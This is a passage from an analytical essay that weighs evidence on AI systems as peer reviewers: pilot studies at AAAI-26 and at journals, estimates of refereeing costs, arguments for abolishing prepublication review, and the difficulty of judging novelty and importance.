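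Authors, referees and senior committee members could then rate both AI and human reviews on nine criteria, using a five-point scale from −2 to 2, and they submitted 5,834 responses. The AI reviews did better on six criteria, with the largest leads for identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points that people had not considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to presentation (0.54). They did worse on the other three. Respondents thought the AI reviews overemphasized minor issues more (0.38), contained more technical errors of their own (0.22) and gave slightly more wrong or unhelpful advice (0.11).

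The AI was better than human reviewers at finding technical errors, but it also made more of them. A reviewer who checks every equation has more chances to do both, and the system apparently misread some equations and tables. In written comments, people praised its concrete suggestions and thoroughness, but complained about nitpicking and excessive length. Their most frequent complaint was that it judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly.

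Among referees and committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said that it had changed their view of the paper. The pilot therefore tested AI as a source of comments and left the judgement almost entirely to humans. It provides little evidence about what would happen if the AI's opinion substantially influenced decisions.

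The survey also has weaknesses. Everyone knew which review came from the AI, and taking part was voluntary. Authors submitted only 575 responses about the conference's almost 23,000 AI reviews. They also supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. This matters because authors have reasons to resent a human review, which came with a score that could get their paper rejected, while the AI review had no score or recommendation. Biswas and colleagues did find that the AI's advantage was larger among authors than among committee members. Resentment cannot explain all of that advantage, though, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

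### Studies at journals

Results from individual journals are mixed. Rajakumar and colleagues compared human and ChatGPT reviews of 119 articles at the medical journal *BMJ Open*. According to King and Worthington's summary, the human referees raised more detailed and more varied points.

The result was different at a cardiology journal. In *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) collected 40 of its manuscripts, half accepted and half rejected, and 77 human reviews. They had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini review the same manuscripts. Two editors who did not know which reviews were AI-written scored the AI ones higher on five of seven criteria, according to King and Worthington. Zancanaro and colleagues consider agreement with the journal's final decision the most important test. That test favors the human referees, since editors normally read their reports before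 deciding.

Lemberger and colleagues (2026), in *How do authors want to use AI for review?*, studied authors who had sent manuscripts to Review Commons, a platform that reviews preprints without accepting or rejecting them. Each author compared an AI review from the company qed with the human reviews of the same manuscript, typically three. Li reports that the authors rated the human reviews better on everything except clarity and politeness. Two of the researchers had founded qed, so any bias they had should have favoured the AI, which makes the result more credible. But the AI review was compared with the combined work of about three people, so it could be rated worse and still be as good as any one of their reviews.

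### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the studies used different judges. GPT-5.5 almost always preferred the AI review, and the former editors did so in 87% of their judgements. Kim's specialists, who checked individual criticisms, put GPT-5.2 at or above the best referee on about half of the papers, and the authors at Review Commons mostly preferred the human reviews. AI reviews seemed to fare worse with judges who knew the subject better, except in the AAAI survey, where authors were more enthusiastic than the committee. Authors are also biased, and Li accepts that they may favour whichever review means less work for them. Specialists with no stake in the paper are probably the best judges, but they are expensive.

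The model and how researchers set it up also matter. King and Worthington found that AI made far fewer incorrect claims than humans, while Kim and colleagues found that it made more than the best referees. The Harvard study used a newer version of Claude, which may explain some of the difference. It also covered papers from other fields and compared the AI with all the reviewers, not just the best one for each paper.

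Biswas and colleagues measured how much an AI reviewer's setup affects its ability to find flaws. They had an AI insert 783 flaws into papers that AAAI had accepted the year before, then checked whether AI reviews caught them. Reviews generated with a single prompt caught 43% of the flaws, while those from the full five-stage system caught 64%. A referee who pastes a PDF into a chatbot may therefore get a considerably weaker review than those that impressed people at AAAI-26.

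All the models in these comparisons are older than the best ones available now. Turner has used Opus 5.5 to review King and Worthington's paper, and *Gemini Scientific Peer Reviews*, a self-published project, presents reviews by Gemini 4 Argon alongside the published referee reports on 100 papers. Unfavourable results for older models may therefore be out of date. But newer models do not necessarily review better. On an automated test that Kim and colleagues built from their ratings, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50.5 out of 100 and its predecessor Opus 4.5 scored 50.9, while GPT-5.4 scored 41.4 and GPT-5.2 scored 47.4. The test rewards an AI for repeating the referees' good criticisms, so a model that finds different but equally valid problems loses points. A limit of five criticisms also lowered scores, and GPT-5.4 reached 58.6 when allowed up to 15.

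Better models will probably misread fewer equations and lose track of fewer supplementary files. Their ignorance of a field's customs may take longer to fix, because referees learn many of these customs by working in the field and seldom write them down. This may also partly explain why results vary between disciplines. AI reviewers are strongest where a paper's claims depend on statistics, code or mathematics, as in computer science and quantitative social science, and most of the evidence comes from such work. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) notes that even business research had no comparable evidence, and these comparisons barely cover the interpretive humanities.

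Finally, the studies tested different functions of a review. The evidence is strongest for improving papers, which was the focus of rapidPeer's reviewers and most of AAAI's criteria. There is also fair evidence that AI can catch errors. Besides the test at AAAI, Li describes a study by Brian and colleagues, posted on the medical preprint server medRxiv, that planted errors in reports of clinical trials and compared who found more. Li accepts that AI is good at spotting errors but thinks the exercise has little in common with ordinary reviewing in the life sciences. Referees more often have to decide whether an unusual choice is a mistake at all, without the definite location and known answer that a planted error has.

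The evidence for AI reviews is weakest for allocation. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, the best result cited for scores comes from Jiang and Ng (2025), whose Stanford Agentic Reviewer agreed with a human reviewer about as well as two humans agreed with each other. They calibrated it on reviews from ICLR, where human referees agree so little that matching their level of agreement is a low bar. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* reports a worse result for earlier models. Human referees recommended rejecting 73% of 300 manuscripts submitted to ophthalmology journals, while ChatGPT and Gemini each recommended rejecting 2%. An AI this lenient might still write useful comments, but its recommendations would give an editor with few places to fill almost no help in choosing between papers. Newer models may be stricter. Turner reports that when the psychologist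 Paul Bloom gave Claude a paper he had already submitted to a leading journal, it recommended rejection and asked for two more studies.

### Reviews that authors must answer

Li looked through about 20 studies that AI tools had helped to find and concluded that none had tested AI reviews in a realistic review cycle. The same objection applies to all of these comparisons. Journals normally require authors to answer each comment when they revise a paper, but authors at AAAI-26 did not have to reply to the AI, and authors who use rapidPeer receive their reviews before they submit. Kim's scientists were rating criticisms of published papers.

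This gap matters because a bad comment does much more harm when authors cannot ignore it. Li once reviewed a paper for which an AI had produced more than 30 bullet points. If 14% to 18% of those were wrong, the rate for AI criticisms in Kim's study, the authors would have had to refute four or five false objections and answer all the trivial ones. The real number could be higher, since Kim's agents could submit only five criticisms and presumably chose their strongest. Authors may also give in to a mistaken demand and run a pointless experiment because that seems safer than arguing. Respondents at AAAI-26 could treat nitpicking and excessive length as an annoyance, but authors who had to answer every comment would spend weeks on them.

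However, Li goes too far in saying that authors and reviewers generally do not find AI reviews better, since respondents to the AAAI survey rated them better on most criteria. The prediction that compulsory replies would turn authors against AI is plausible but untested. Authors also have to deal with false and trivial comments from human referees. In Kim's study, 21% of the criticisms from the lowest-rated referees were incorrect, a higher share than for any of the three models. A journal could limit an AI to five criticisms, or have an editor mark the ones that need an answer, although judging them would take the editor time.

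A trial could settle much of this. A journal would replace one human report with an AI report for randomly selected manuscripts, and require authors to answer every comment without telling them which report the AI wrote. It would record how long the replies took and then ask specialists to compare the revised papers. They could check whether serious errors remained and whether the revisions had improved the papers, which King and Worthington did not measure.

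## The argument for doing without human referees

Some proposals already go further than such a trial. The strongest case for replacing human referees runs as follows:

1. Journals review papers to improve them and to select which ones to publish.
2. AI does this at least as well as the referees a journal can actually get.
3. AI is faster and cheaper.
4. Human review has no special claim that outweighs these advantages.
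5. Journals should therefore use AI instead of human referees.

The first premise is mostly right, but it leaves out certification. An AI that improved and selected papers well might still not give outsiders a guarantee they would accept. The other premises need more evidence.

### The referee a journal can actually get

Paul Bloom edits the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. In a *Chronicle of Higher Education* essay that Turner summarises, he argues that AI reviewers should be compared with the median human reviewer, who is tired and overburdened and reviews for free because promotion committees expect it. Comparing AI with an attentive specialist is of little use to an editor if that specialist has declined to review the paper.

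Many researchers decline to referee papers. Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues report in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* that researchers accepted 43.6% of review invitations from five Elsevier journals in 2010 but only 30.9% in 2017. On the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, the radiologist Michael Bruno writes that willingness is now often the main qualification for a referee.

Referees who agree to review a paper often miss its weaknesses. Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which Godlee and colleagues planted eight weaknesses in a medical manuscript. Referees found two on average, and 16% found none. Training programmes have since improved detection only slightly, and the improvement did not last. An author's reputation also influences referees. At one computer science conference where referees could see authors' names, their odds of recommending acceptance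 were 1.63 times as high for papers by famous authors.

Bloom's standard is therefore low, and AI reviews have already beaten the much stronger reviewers in King and Worthington's study. The premise about quality is probably true for comments that help authors improve quantitative papers. It is much less certain for selecting papers, where the evidence is weak. Li rejects the premise for ordinary journal review, where authors must answer every comment.

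Bloom's comparison also leaves out what a human report adds to an AI one. Kim and colleagues' AI reviewers missed about half of the specific criticisms that human referees made, so a journal might gain from having both reports even if the AI's is better. Anyone who proposes dropping human referees has to show that the lost criticisms are worth less than the time they take. A rule against all human referees would also dismiss the best along with the median, though editors often know who the best are.

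### What refereeing costs

Jacobson (2025), in *AI peer review needs to be peer-reviewed*, makes a simple estimate of the time spent on refereeing. If 30,000 journals each publish 50 papers a year, with two referees per paper and four hours per review, then 1.5 million papers need 3 million reviews, which take 12 million hours. This counts only published papers, and Jacobson thinks rejections may multiply the burden by five or more, to at least 60 million hours.

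Aczel and colleagues' published estimate for 2020 is higher still, at well over 100 million hours according to Porsdam Mann and colleagues, or at least eight times Jacobson's basic figure. Fifty papers per journal may be too few. Bruno counts more than 40,000 journals, and a reader who had seen submission figures for thousands of them commented that about 130 submissions a year was typical. If two referees spent four hours each on every submission, the total would be about 42 million hours. That is well short of Aczel's estimate, but it suggests 12 million is a minimum.

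Aczel and colleagues valued the time of reviewers in the United States alone at over $1.5 billion. A later estimate by LeBlanc and colleagues, which includes reviews of rejected papers, put the worldwide value at about $6 billion a year.

AI reviews cost far less. The official AI reviews at AAAI-26 cost under a dollar each, so Jacobson's 3 million reviews would cost less than $3 million. At four hours per review, Aczel's 100 million hours would correspond to 25 million reviews, which would cost less than $25 million. Even if much more thorough AI reviews cost $20 each, those 25 million would cost $500 million, a twelfth of the $6 billion.

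However, journals do not pay most of their referees, so a journal that switched to AI would take on a new expense, while researchers and their employers would save the time. The dollar also leaves out the work of running the system and the time that editors and authors spend on its output. In Jacobson's calculation, two human reports take eight hours of referees' time. The AI review that Li saw had more than 30 points, and if each took a quarter of an hour to answer, the authors would also spend about eight hours. Not all of that would be extra work, since they would have had to answer human referees too, but one pointless experiment could easily use up the time saved.

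In theory, AI's advantage in speed is just as large. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite typical delays of 9 to 18 months between submission and publication, while all the AI reviews at AAAI-26 took less than a day. Part of the human delay is time spent waiting for referees. Turner and two colleagues wrote a paper proposing AI as quality control for peer review, and revised it for a journal in less than a week. It then spent over six months in review because at least one referee was unavailable or did not respond.

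But editors also take time to decide and authors take time to revise. Porsdam Mann and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether AI help shortens the whole process. Faster and cheaper reviews could also attract more submissions, which would offset some of the gain.

These delays give journals a reason to replace referees with AI openly rather than have referees use it secretly. Nesseler (2026), in *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, considers it unacceptable for authors to wait half a year for reports that their own AI could have produced in seconds. If a referee secretly pastes in a chatbot's review, the authors still wait as long as they would for a human's.

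### Abolishing review before publication

The boldest support for the premise that human review has no special claim comes from the philosophers Heesen and Bright (2021), who were not writing about AI. Their paper *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* argues that journals should stop reviewing papers before publication. Critics who think only peers may judge research reject the premise. Times Higher Education's *AI is not a peer, so it can’t do peer review*, for instance, points out that authors can question and persuade a human referee.

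Under their proposal, authors decide when a paper is ready and publish it on a public archive. Journals then review the archived papers and select some for their collections. Parts of mathematics and physics already work roughly like this.

Heesen and Bright ask which system would produce the most knowledge in the least time. They imagine a table with a score for each consequence. An option gets a 1 if present evidence clearly favours it, and both get a 0 if the evidence favours neither. Filled in from their arguments, the table looks like this:

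| Consequence | Keep review | Abolish it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of sharing results | 0 | 1 | Others can build on a paper at once |
| Use of researchers' time | 0 | 1 | Researchers choose what to review |
| Gender gap in publications | 0 | 1 | Women who expect biased referees spend longer on each paper |
| Library budgets | 0 | 1 | A public archive costs about $10 per paper to maintain |
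| Careers | 0 | 1 | Citations and prizes reflect more people's judgement |
| Power of gatekeepers | 0 | 1 | A paper's reputation depends less on a few editors |
| Sorting papers by merit | 0 | 0 | Referees agree too little |
| Catching fraud | 0 | 0 | Referees rarely detect it |
| Research fashions | 0 | 0 | Researchers still need their peers' attention |
| Guarantee for outsiders | 0 | 0 | Too little evidence |
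| Attention for unknown researchers | 0 | 0 | Too little evidence |

Because every 1 in the table is in the same column, the comparison does not require weighting the consequences by importance. The paper stresses that the result depends on present evidence and could change.

If Heesen and Bright are right, removing human referees from prepublication review does not make peer review less legitimate, because those referees did not make its verdicts more trustworthy. This conclusion covers only the production of knowledge. They explicitly leave out an overall assessment of fairness, which matters a great deal to an author whose job depends on the verdict.

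Heesen and Bright's argument is also awkward for supporters of AI referees, because it undermines the premise that journals should select papers before publishing them. AI would remove much of the delay and the demand on researchers' time, but a journal that let an AI decide what to publish would still be selecting papers in advance. Heesen and Bright want more people to judge each paper, after it has been published.

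Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2022), in *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, develop this idea using results about group decisions. According to the best-known theorem, a majority becomes more reliable as more judges vote, provided that each judge is right more often than wrong and that they make their mistakes independently. If each is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. Running one AI model 101 times would not have the same effect, because the runs would share many of their mistakes.

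### Replies to Heesen and Bright

*Peer review may not be such a bad idea* (2022), a reply to Heesen and Bright in the same journal, lists three things they failed to consider: the burden that changing the system would place on research, how review before publication can prevent bias, and the harm from the larger number of papers that would appear.

AI refereeing within existing journals would largely avoid the first problem, since authors would submit papers much as they do now. Journals could also continue to guard against bias by hiding authors' names, which is hard to do once a paper is public. King and Worthington cite concerns that models have learned to favour authors from prestigious institutions, so hiding names would matter for AI reviewers too.

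The harm that a flood of bad papers would do is more contentious. *The dance of the naked emperors*, an essay by another opponent of peer review, answers that bad papers are already everywhere and researchers learn to ignore them like junk mail. It argues that science depends on how many good papers it produces, and that bad ones do little damage. That is plausible for specialists, but a journalist or patient cannot always recognise a bad paper. Heesen and Bright admit that the guarantee peer review gives outsiders is a difficulty for their proposal, but they argue that people already trust peer review too much and that journals could provide a better guarantee by selecting papers after publication.

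Heesen and Bright are less confident about the Matthew effect, the tendency of famous researchers to receive more credit than others for similar work. A journal can bring readers to an unknown author, whereas readers of an open archive may pick names they know. Daily Nous' *An Opportunity for Reforming Peer Review* (2024), a guest post proposing an open archive for philosophy, discusses the same worry that well-known philosophers would dominate. Heesen and Bright reply that peer review has its own prestige bias, and that researchers can gain an advantage by finding good work that others overlook. They also suggest that editors could ask people to review newly published papers.

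Such requests would probably be necessary. Bruno reports that very few papers on the preprint sites bioRxiv and medRxiv receive any comments, although both sites invite them, which gives little reason to expect a system of voluntary review to work. An AI could at least give every new paper one review, as advice to its author and readers, without deciding whether the paper is published. That would fit Heesen and Bright's proposal better than an AI that replaces referees at a journal.

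They also seem too harsh in giving human referees no credit for sorting papers, since the NeurIPS committees agreed more than chance would predict. Some of that agreement, however, may reflect a shared preference for fashionable work.

### An official prompt and a letter of disagreements

Turner describes King and Worthington's sketch of how to use AI within the present journal system. The journal publishes an official prompt for reviewing papers. Authors run it on their draft, revise, and repeat as often as they like. They then submit the paper with the final AI review and a letter explaining any open questions or disagreements with it. The editor reads these alongside a second AI review, generated from a prompt the journal keeps private. Human referees review only the hard cases, and the editor makes the decision. Turner notes that Bloom had half-seriously proposed something very similar.

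If editors sent one paper in five to human referees, Jacobson's 12 million hours would fall to 2.4 million. Authors would also get most of their criticism before submission, when they can still act on it without losing months. The letter partly addresses Li's objection, because authors could explain why a criticism is false instead of running a needless experiment to satisfy it. But an editor would still have to work out whether the authors were right, often without a specialist's knowledge of the subject.

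The private prompt is a sensible precaution against authors who revise a paper only until the public prompt produces praise. It helps less if both prompts run on the same model, since the model will probably miss the same flaws with both. An editor will notice when the AI reviews disagree with each other or with the authors, but a paper with a serious error that both reviews missed will look like an easy case. Journals could estimate how often this happens by also sending a random sample of the easy cases to human referees.

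Authors can also see from a public prompt what the journal rewards. Jessica warns that even AI checks meant only to inform human reviewers will encourage more of the work that passes them. If the AI must check whether a study was preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plan in advance, researchers may focus on displaying rigour and neglect theory or exploratory work. Human referees also have predictable preferences, but authors cannot repeatedly test a draft against them before submitting it.

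### AI under human supervision

Many researchers want to use AI extensively without giving up human referees. Porsdam Mann and colleagues agree with Bloom that AI tools should be compared with peer review as it is and not, in their words, with "a romanticized ideal". They think that supervised AI could improve error detection and reduce referees' workload without displacing human judgement, and they call for limited trials. They accept much of the case on speed and cost but reject the premise that AI can already do the whole job as well as human referees. Some of their caution reflects the evidence they had, much of it from models such as GPT-4, and newer results have weakened the case for that caution.

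In March 2026, Turner, Agnieszka Swiatecka-Urban and Arjun Krishnan proposed using AI for quality control and consistency while humans judged novelty and feasibility. In response to King and Worthington's study, Turner later wrote that this division might be "a little too conservative" for the part of reviewing that helps authors improve a paper. But Turner still thinks that an accountable person must decide whether a paper is important enough to publish. Turner therefore rejects the premise that human review has no special claim, and a better model would not remove this objection.

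UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire* takes a similar position and adds conditions. Journals should use AI only for tasks whose results they can check, authors should have a right to respond, and human reviewers should remain responsible for the final judgement. Jacobson wants journals to run AI and human reviews in parallel first, showing referees the AI's report only after they have finished their own. AAAI-27 used the same order. Such trials could reveal fields in which AI and human reviews nearly always agree, and Jacobson accepts that those fields may be better suited to switching to AI.

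Proper supervision takes time, which is a difficulty for all these proposals. A referee who still reads the paper and checks the AI's criticisms may save little time, while one who skips the reading has left the review to the AI. Bruno expects that AI will probably not make peer review easier for reviewers, editors or authors. Even if it cut each four-hour review to three hours, referees would still spend 9 million of Jacobson's 12 million hours. Defenders of supervision have to show that human judgement is worth that time.

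## Judging novelty and importance

Turner, Swiatecka-Urban and Krishnan would let AI handle quality control but leave judgments of novelty to humans, and many researchers who accept AI for finding errors take roughly the same position. The AAAI-26 pilot seems to support them, since the most frequent complaint about its AI reviews was that they judged novelty and importance poorly. But this division only makes sense if humans judge novelty well, or if there is some other reason to leave it to them.

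### Criteria without a right answer

In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) collected ten criteria from thirteen sets of reviewer guidelines. For each criterion, they asked whether anyone can reliably establish the right answer by the time the editor has to decide.

| Right answer at decision time | Criteria | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly available | Complete reporting | Omissions are visible in the manuscript |
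| Partly available | Technical correctness, adequate methods, coverage of the literature, reproducibility, ethics | Some problems only come to light later, or only an expert would see them |
| Unavailable | Novelty, significance, fit with the venue, clarity | The answer depends on the reader, the field's standards or the future |

Correctness is only in the middle group, because reviewers can miss a deep error that nobody finds until years later. Checking a paper is therefore less clear-cut than the usual division of labour suggests.

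Wang and colleagues also list what makes referees apply each criterion differently. For technical correctness, the factors include the referee's effort and means of verifying a claim. For novelty and significance, they are only the referee's expertise, familiarity with the topic, preferences and view of which research is worth pursuing. If that is right, an AI that checks every equation has a large advantage in judging correctness but hardly any in judging importance.

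Novelty only partly belongs in the last group, though. If a referee finds an older paper with the same method and the same result, the new paper isn't novel, and anyone can confirm this. But the question of whether a difference from earlier work is big enough to count as an advance has no answer. AI may be good at finding earlier work that matches a new paper but poor at judging whether a difference is an advance. In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) found that their AI reviewers covered the literature well but were weak at assessing new methods and theoretical contributions.

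### Two conclusions from one premise

The lack of right answers gives defenders of human judgement an argument:

1. When an editor decides on a paper, nobody can establish how important it is.
2. Without right answers, nobody can train an AI to judge importance or test whether it does so well.
3. A journal should not rely on a judge whose ability nobody can test.
4. Journals should therefore leave importance to human referees.

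But the second premise is just as true of humans. Wang and colleagues point out that AI reviewers learn from old reviews, which record what referees thought, not whether they were right. They add that there is no accepted standard for a good human review, so efforts to train better referees have no reliable target either. Someone who wants to replace referees can therefore conclude from the same premise that humans have no proven advantage, so the journal may as well use the cheaper judge. Neither conclusion follows, because a lack of evidence that one judge is better does not show that the two are equally good. Wang and colleagues would instead limit how far any unverified judgement can influence a decision, whether a human or an AI made it.

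The second premise is also too strong. An importance judgement that nobody can check today may be checkable in ten years, and AI can learn this kind of judgement where records of the outcome exist. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) looked at points in long tasks where an AI agent could take one of two directions and the record showed which turned out better. When a model trained on such choices advised another agent on new tasks, that agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%. A paper's importance takes longer to emerge than those outcomes and is harder to score, since people may never agree on it.

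A better defence of human referees is that importance is a matter of a community's shared taste, as ICLR's chairs describe significance, rather than a hidden fact. On this view, researchers who find a paper significant are expressing the taste that the conference exists to serve, not making a forecast that could turn out wrong. An AI therefore judges well if it can predict what they would say. Two studies have tested how well AI does this.

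### Predicting a conference's decisions

Sahu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, a model with freely downloadable weights, review 1,963 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. The model reviewed each paper in several roles, including a theorist, an empiricist and a permissive reviewer inclined to accept. It then acted as area chair, checking the reviewers' claims against the paper and giving a verdict. This verdict matched the conference's decision to accept or reject for 81.8% of the papers, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer and 92.4% for the top 1% of reviewers. No single AI role matched the decision for more than 71.9% of the papers.

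As in the cardiology journal's study, the comparison was biased towards the human referees, because their ratings had helped produce the decisions used as the right answers. Allowing for that bias, the AI may have done as well as the average referee, or better.

The sample was also easier to judge than a real conference's submissions. It included every paper that ICLR had chosen for a talk or a "spotlight", and these made up two thirds of the accepted papers in the sample, compared with 16% of all the papers ICLR accepted that year. Always answering "reject" would have been right 55% of the time. Both the AI and the referees would probably do worse on a normal mix, which has more papers near the threshold. Nearly all the AI roles also had trouble distinguishing the papers chosen for talks from the spotlights. That choice presumably depends more on importance than on correctness, because ICLR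 had judged both groups good enough to accept.

### Predicting what experts prefer

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested the judgement of importance more directly in *TASTE*. They used proposals for AI safety research, which had no results to check, so the question was mostly which project was more worth doing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

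For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and still felt strongly confident after the discussion. They estimate that other researchers would share this preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time. Most of the others scored near chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little. But general progress in AI has not brought a matching improvement on this test.

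Opus had written each proposal in answer to a question, and part of the gap arose because the models gave too much weight to how well the proposal answered that question, despite instructions not to. On pairs of proposals that answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%. One reader who commented on *TASTE* at the online forum LessWrong doubted that the humans or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, whereas Jacobson assumes that a referee spends four hours on a paper.

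The study's results reflect less well on the experts than the 77% suggests. Before the discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements made with strong confidence after the discussion, but was between 42% and 59% for every other combination of confidence and stage. Those confident judgements made up only 65 of the 353 comparisons after the discussion (18%), and a conference also has to decide on the papers where experts show no such clear agreement.

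Still, the 68% agreement is evidence that experts' judgments have some shared basis. Baig and colleagues compared researchers from different discussion pairs, so the higher agreement can't simply be the result of one persuading the other.

They also analysed recordings of the discussions to find out why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. An AI could help with both. In another 23% the researchers had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new settings, and running the study might eventually show who was right. But in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which no experiment could settle. These cases are the strongest argument for leaving the decision to members of the field, though they also mean that a different referee could reasonably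 have decided the other way.

### Why past verdicts are a poor guide to importance

Both studies scored an AI by its agreement with people. If a conference's verdicts are right 80% of the time, a perfect judge would agree with only 80% of them, while a judge that copied every verdict, including the mistakes, would score 100%. An accuracy of 81.8% at predicting ICLR's decisions is therefore compatible with good or poor judgement. Training an AI to raise that score could make its judgement worse if it learned to reproduce the referees' prejudices.

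This objection is weaker if importance is only the community's taste. But few researchers would accept that a rejected paper that later transformed their field was unimportant until they changed their minds about it. When most people call work important, they are at least partly predicting what others will do with it.

Later outcomes can test that prediction, though every available measure has its own bias. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained a model on 700,000 matched pairs of papers to recognise which one would have more impact, measured by citations, and it did better than leading general models such as GPT-5.2. However, researchers are more likely to cite a paper if its authors are famous or a leading venue accepted it, so citations partly reflect past acceptance decisions.

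*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four areas of computing up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared these with the papers published in those areas in 2026. The proposals fell well short of matching the papers. The gap was mostly in turning a direction into a concrete approach, and less in finding the directions researchers were working on.

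A test like this would penalise an AI for a brilliant idea that everyone else had overlooked. To see whether that was happening, experts also rated proposals and papers without knowing which were which. They gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, so most of the agents' unusual ideas were probably weak. But the experts were judging ideas that nobody had tried, and *The Tasteful Agent* notes that such judgements often flip after someone carries out the work.

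Other tests suggest that AI judges better once someone has chosen the question. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model beat human experts at choosing experiments when the problem was given and the results could be scored. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI research with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. These results give some support to the usual division of labour, at least for now, but the support is indirect because a referee judges a question that someone else has already chosen.

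### Integrity checks and quality filters

A journal might try to avoid judging importance by having AI check for signs of good research. In the Columbia blog post on AI review, Jessica Hullman separates two kinds of check that people who propose this often confuse. Integrity checks look for basic violations such as plagiarism, fake citations, or missing data and code. Quality filters, which she calls "epistemic filters", check whether a study was preregistered, whether its result is statistically significant, or whether that result holds up when the analysis changes.

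Integrity checks are less controversial because invented references are a defect whatever the journal is looking for, though passing the checks doesn't make a paper good. A quality filter is meant to measure how good a paper is. That question has no answer, so the filter substitutes one that does, such as whether the study was preregistered. An AI can check this reliably, but a careful study of a trivial question may be preregistered, and an important theory usually won't be.

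Authors do more of whatever passes a check, so every filter changes which research people carry out, even if a human makes every decision. Some researchers say venues should wait for checks that authors cannot game. Jessica Hullman thinks that no such checks exist and that anyone who builds a review tool should state its assumptions openly: what quality its signal is supposed to indicate, how the signal relates to that quality, and what the journal will do with the result. People in the field can then argue about whether they accept the trade-offs.

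Human referees also steer research by favouring the topics and methods they like, but their preferences differ and are harder to inspect. An official AI filter applies the same preferences to every submission, which gives those preferences more influence but also makes them easier to criticise and change.

The value of selecting papers by statistical significance depends heavily on the journal's aim. Suppose 1,000 studies each measure a real positive effect equal to the study's standard error, the typical size of its random error. About 840 will correctly find a positive effect and 160 will wrongly find a negative one. If the journal accepts only results that are significant at the usual 5% level, about 170 studies pass, and 99% of those have the right sign. This filter is very useful if the journal's aim is to establish whether a treatment helps or harms.

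The same filter misleads editors about the size of the effect, because only unusually high estimates pass. On average, these estimates are about two and a half times too large.

A significance filter is worse still for a journal looking for new theories. It screens out a paper that proposes a new explanation for a puzzling result if the small first experiment supporting it falls short of significance, but passes one that measures a familiar effect for the tenth time in a very large sample. A theoretical paper with no experiment has nothing to test for significance, so the journal must either exempt it or reject it for lacking a test it didn't need. If the journal keeps the filter for years, researchers who want to publish there will have good reason to repeat familiar measurements rather than propose new explanations.

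### A paper that breaks with its field

The hardest paper for any reviewer to judge is one that rejects an assumption nearly everyone in its field shares. One reviewer might be an AI trained on that field's literature, and the other a senior researcher who built a career on the assumption.

The AI's training data contains thousands of papers that take the assumption for granted and few that question it. If the data also includes old reviews, it contains many in which referees dismiss such challenges. The AI's developers may also have instructed it to be suspicious. *AI-Driven Scholarly Peer Review via Persistent Workflow Prompting, Meta-Prompting, and Meta-Reasoning* (2025) describes how to write a referee's feeling that a result is "too good to be true" into an AI's instructions. Its example is a paper that claimed to use slow evaporation and distillation to produce water rich in a rare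 form of oxygen, a normally expensive product. The claim looked doubtful partly because it would have disrupted an existing market and partly because the methods were so ordinary. Those are sensible grounds for doubt, but they would also count against a real breakthrough that used simple methods.

The senior researcher has other reasons to resist new work. Wang and colleagues list direct rivalry among the conflicts of interest that can lead referees to mark a paper down on purpose. This is hard to detect because nobody can prove that a low score for significance is wrong. Even an honest referee may prefer work that continues their own. Referees who fear retaliation may give a borderline rating, and editors with few places to fill may be more cautious about uncertain work.

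An AI has no career to protect, but a senior researcher may know things the literature leaves out, such as which experiments failed and which assumptions people adopted only for convenience. Someone who has worked with an assumption for thirty years may be the first to recognize a serious challenge to it.

Most papers that contradict their field are wrong, so a reviewer who objects to one will usually be right. Suppose five out of a hundred such papers are correct. A reviewer who rejects them all is right 95% of the time but loses all five correct papers. A second reviewer accepts twenty, including four of the correct ones, and so makes seventeen mistakes and is right 83% of the time. The first reviewer scores higher on overall accuracy, the measure used for ReviewerToo, but most readers would rather have the four correct papers.

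It is unclear whether human or AI referees would treat an unorthodox paper better, and there seems to be no study that compares them. Famous papers that journals once rejected would make a poor test, because current models' training data includes how those papers were later received. A fairer test would be to train a model only on text from before a certain year, give it papers from just after that year, and compare its reports with the original referees' reports where these survive.

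Until someone runs such a test, an editor can at least ask the AI the narrower question of whether the results would follow if the paper's assumption were true. This is mostly a question about correctness, and a model can answer it without accepting the assumption. The editor can also ask the senior researcher, who may find it harder to set the old assumption aside. If the reasoning holds up, the editor still has to decide whether to publish a paper that is probably wrong but would matter a great deal if it were right. A referee with no stake in the dispute, perhaps from a neighbouring field, would give better advice on that decision than the AI or the senior researcher.

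## Shared errors and gaming when a few models review everything

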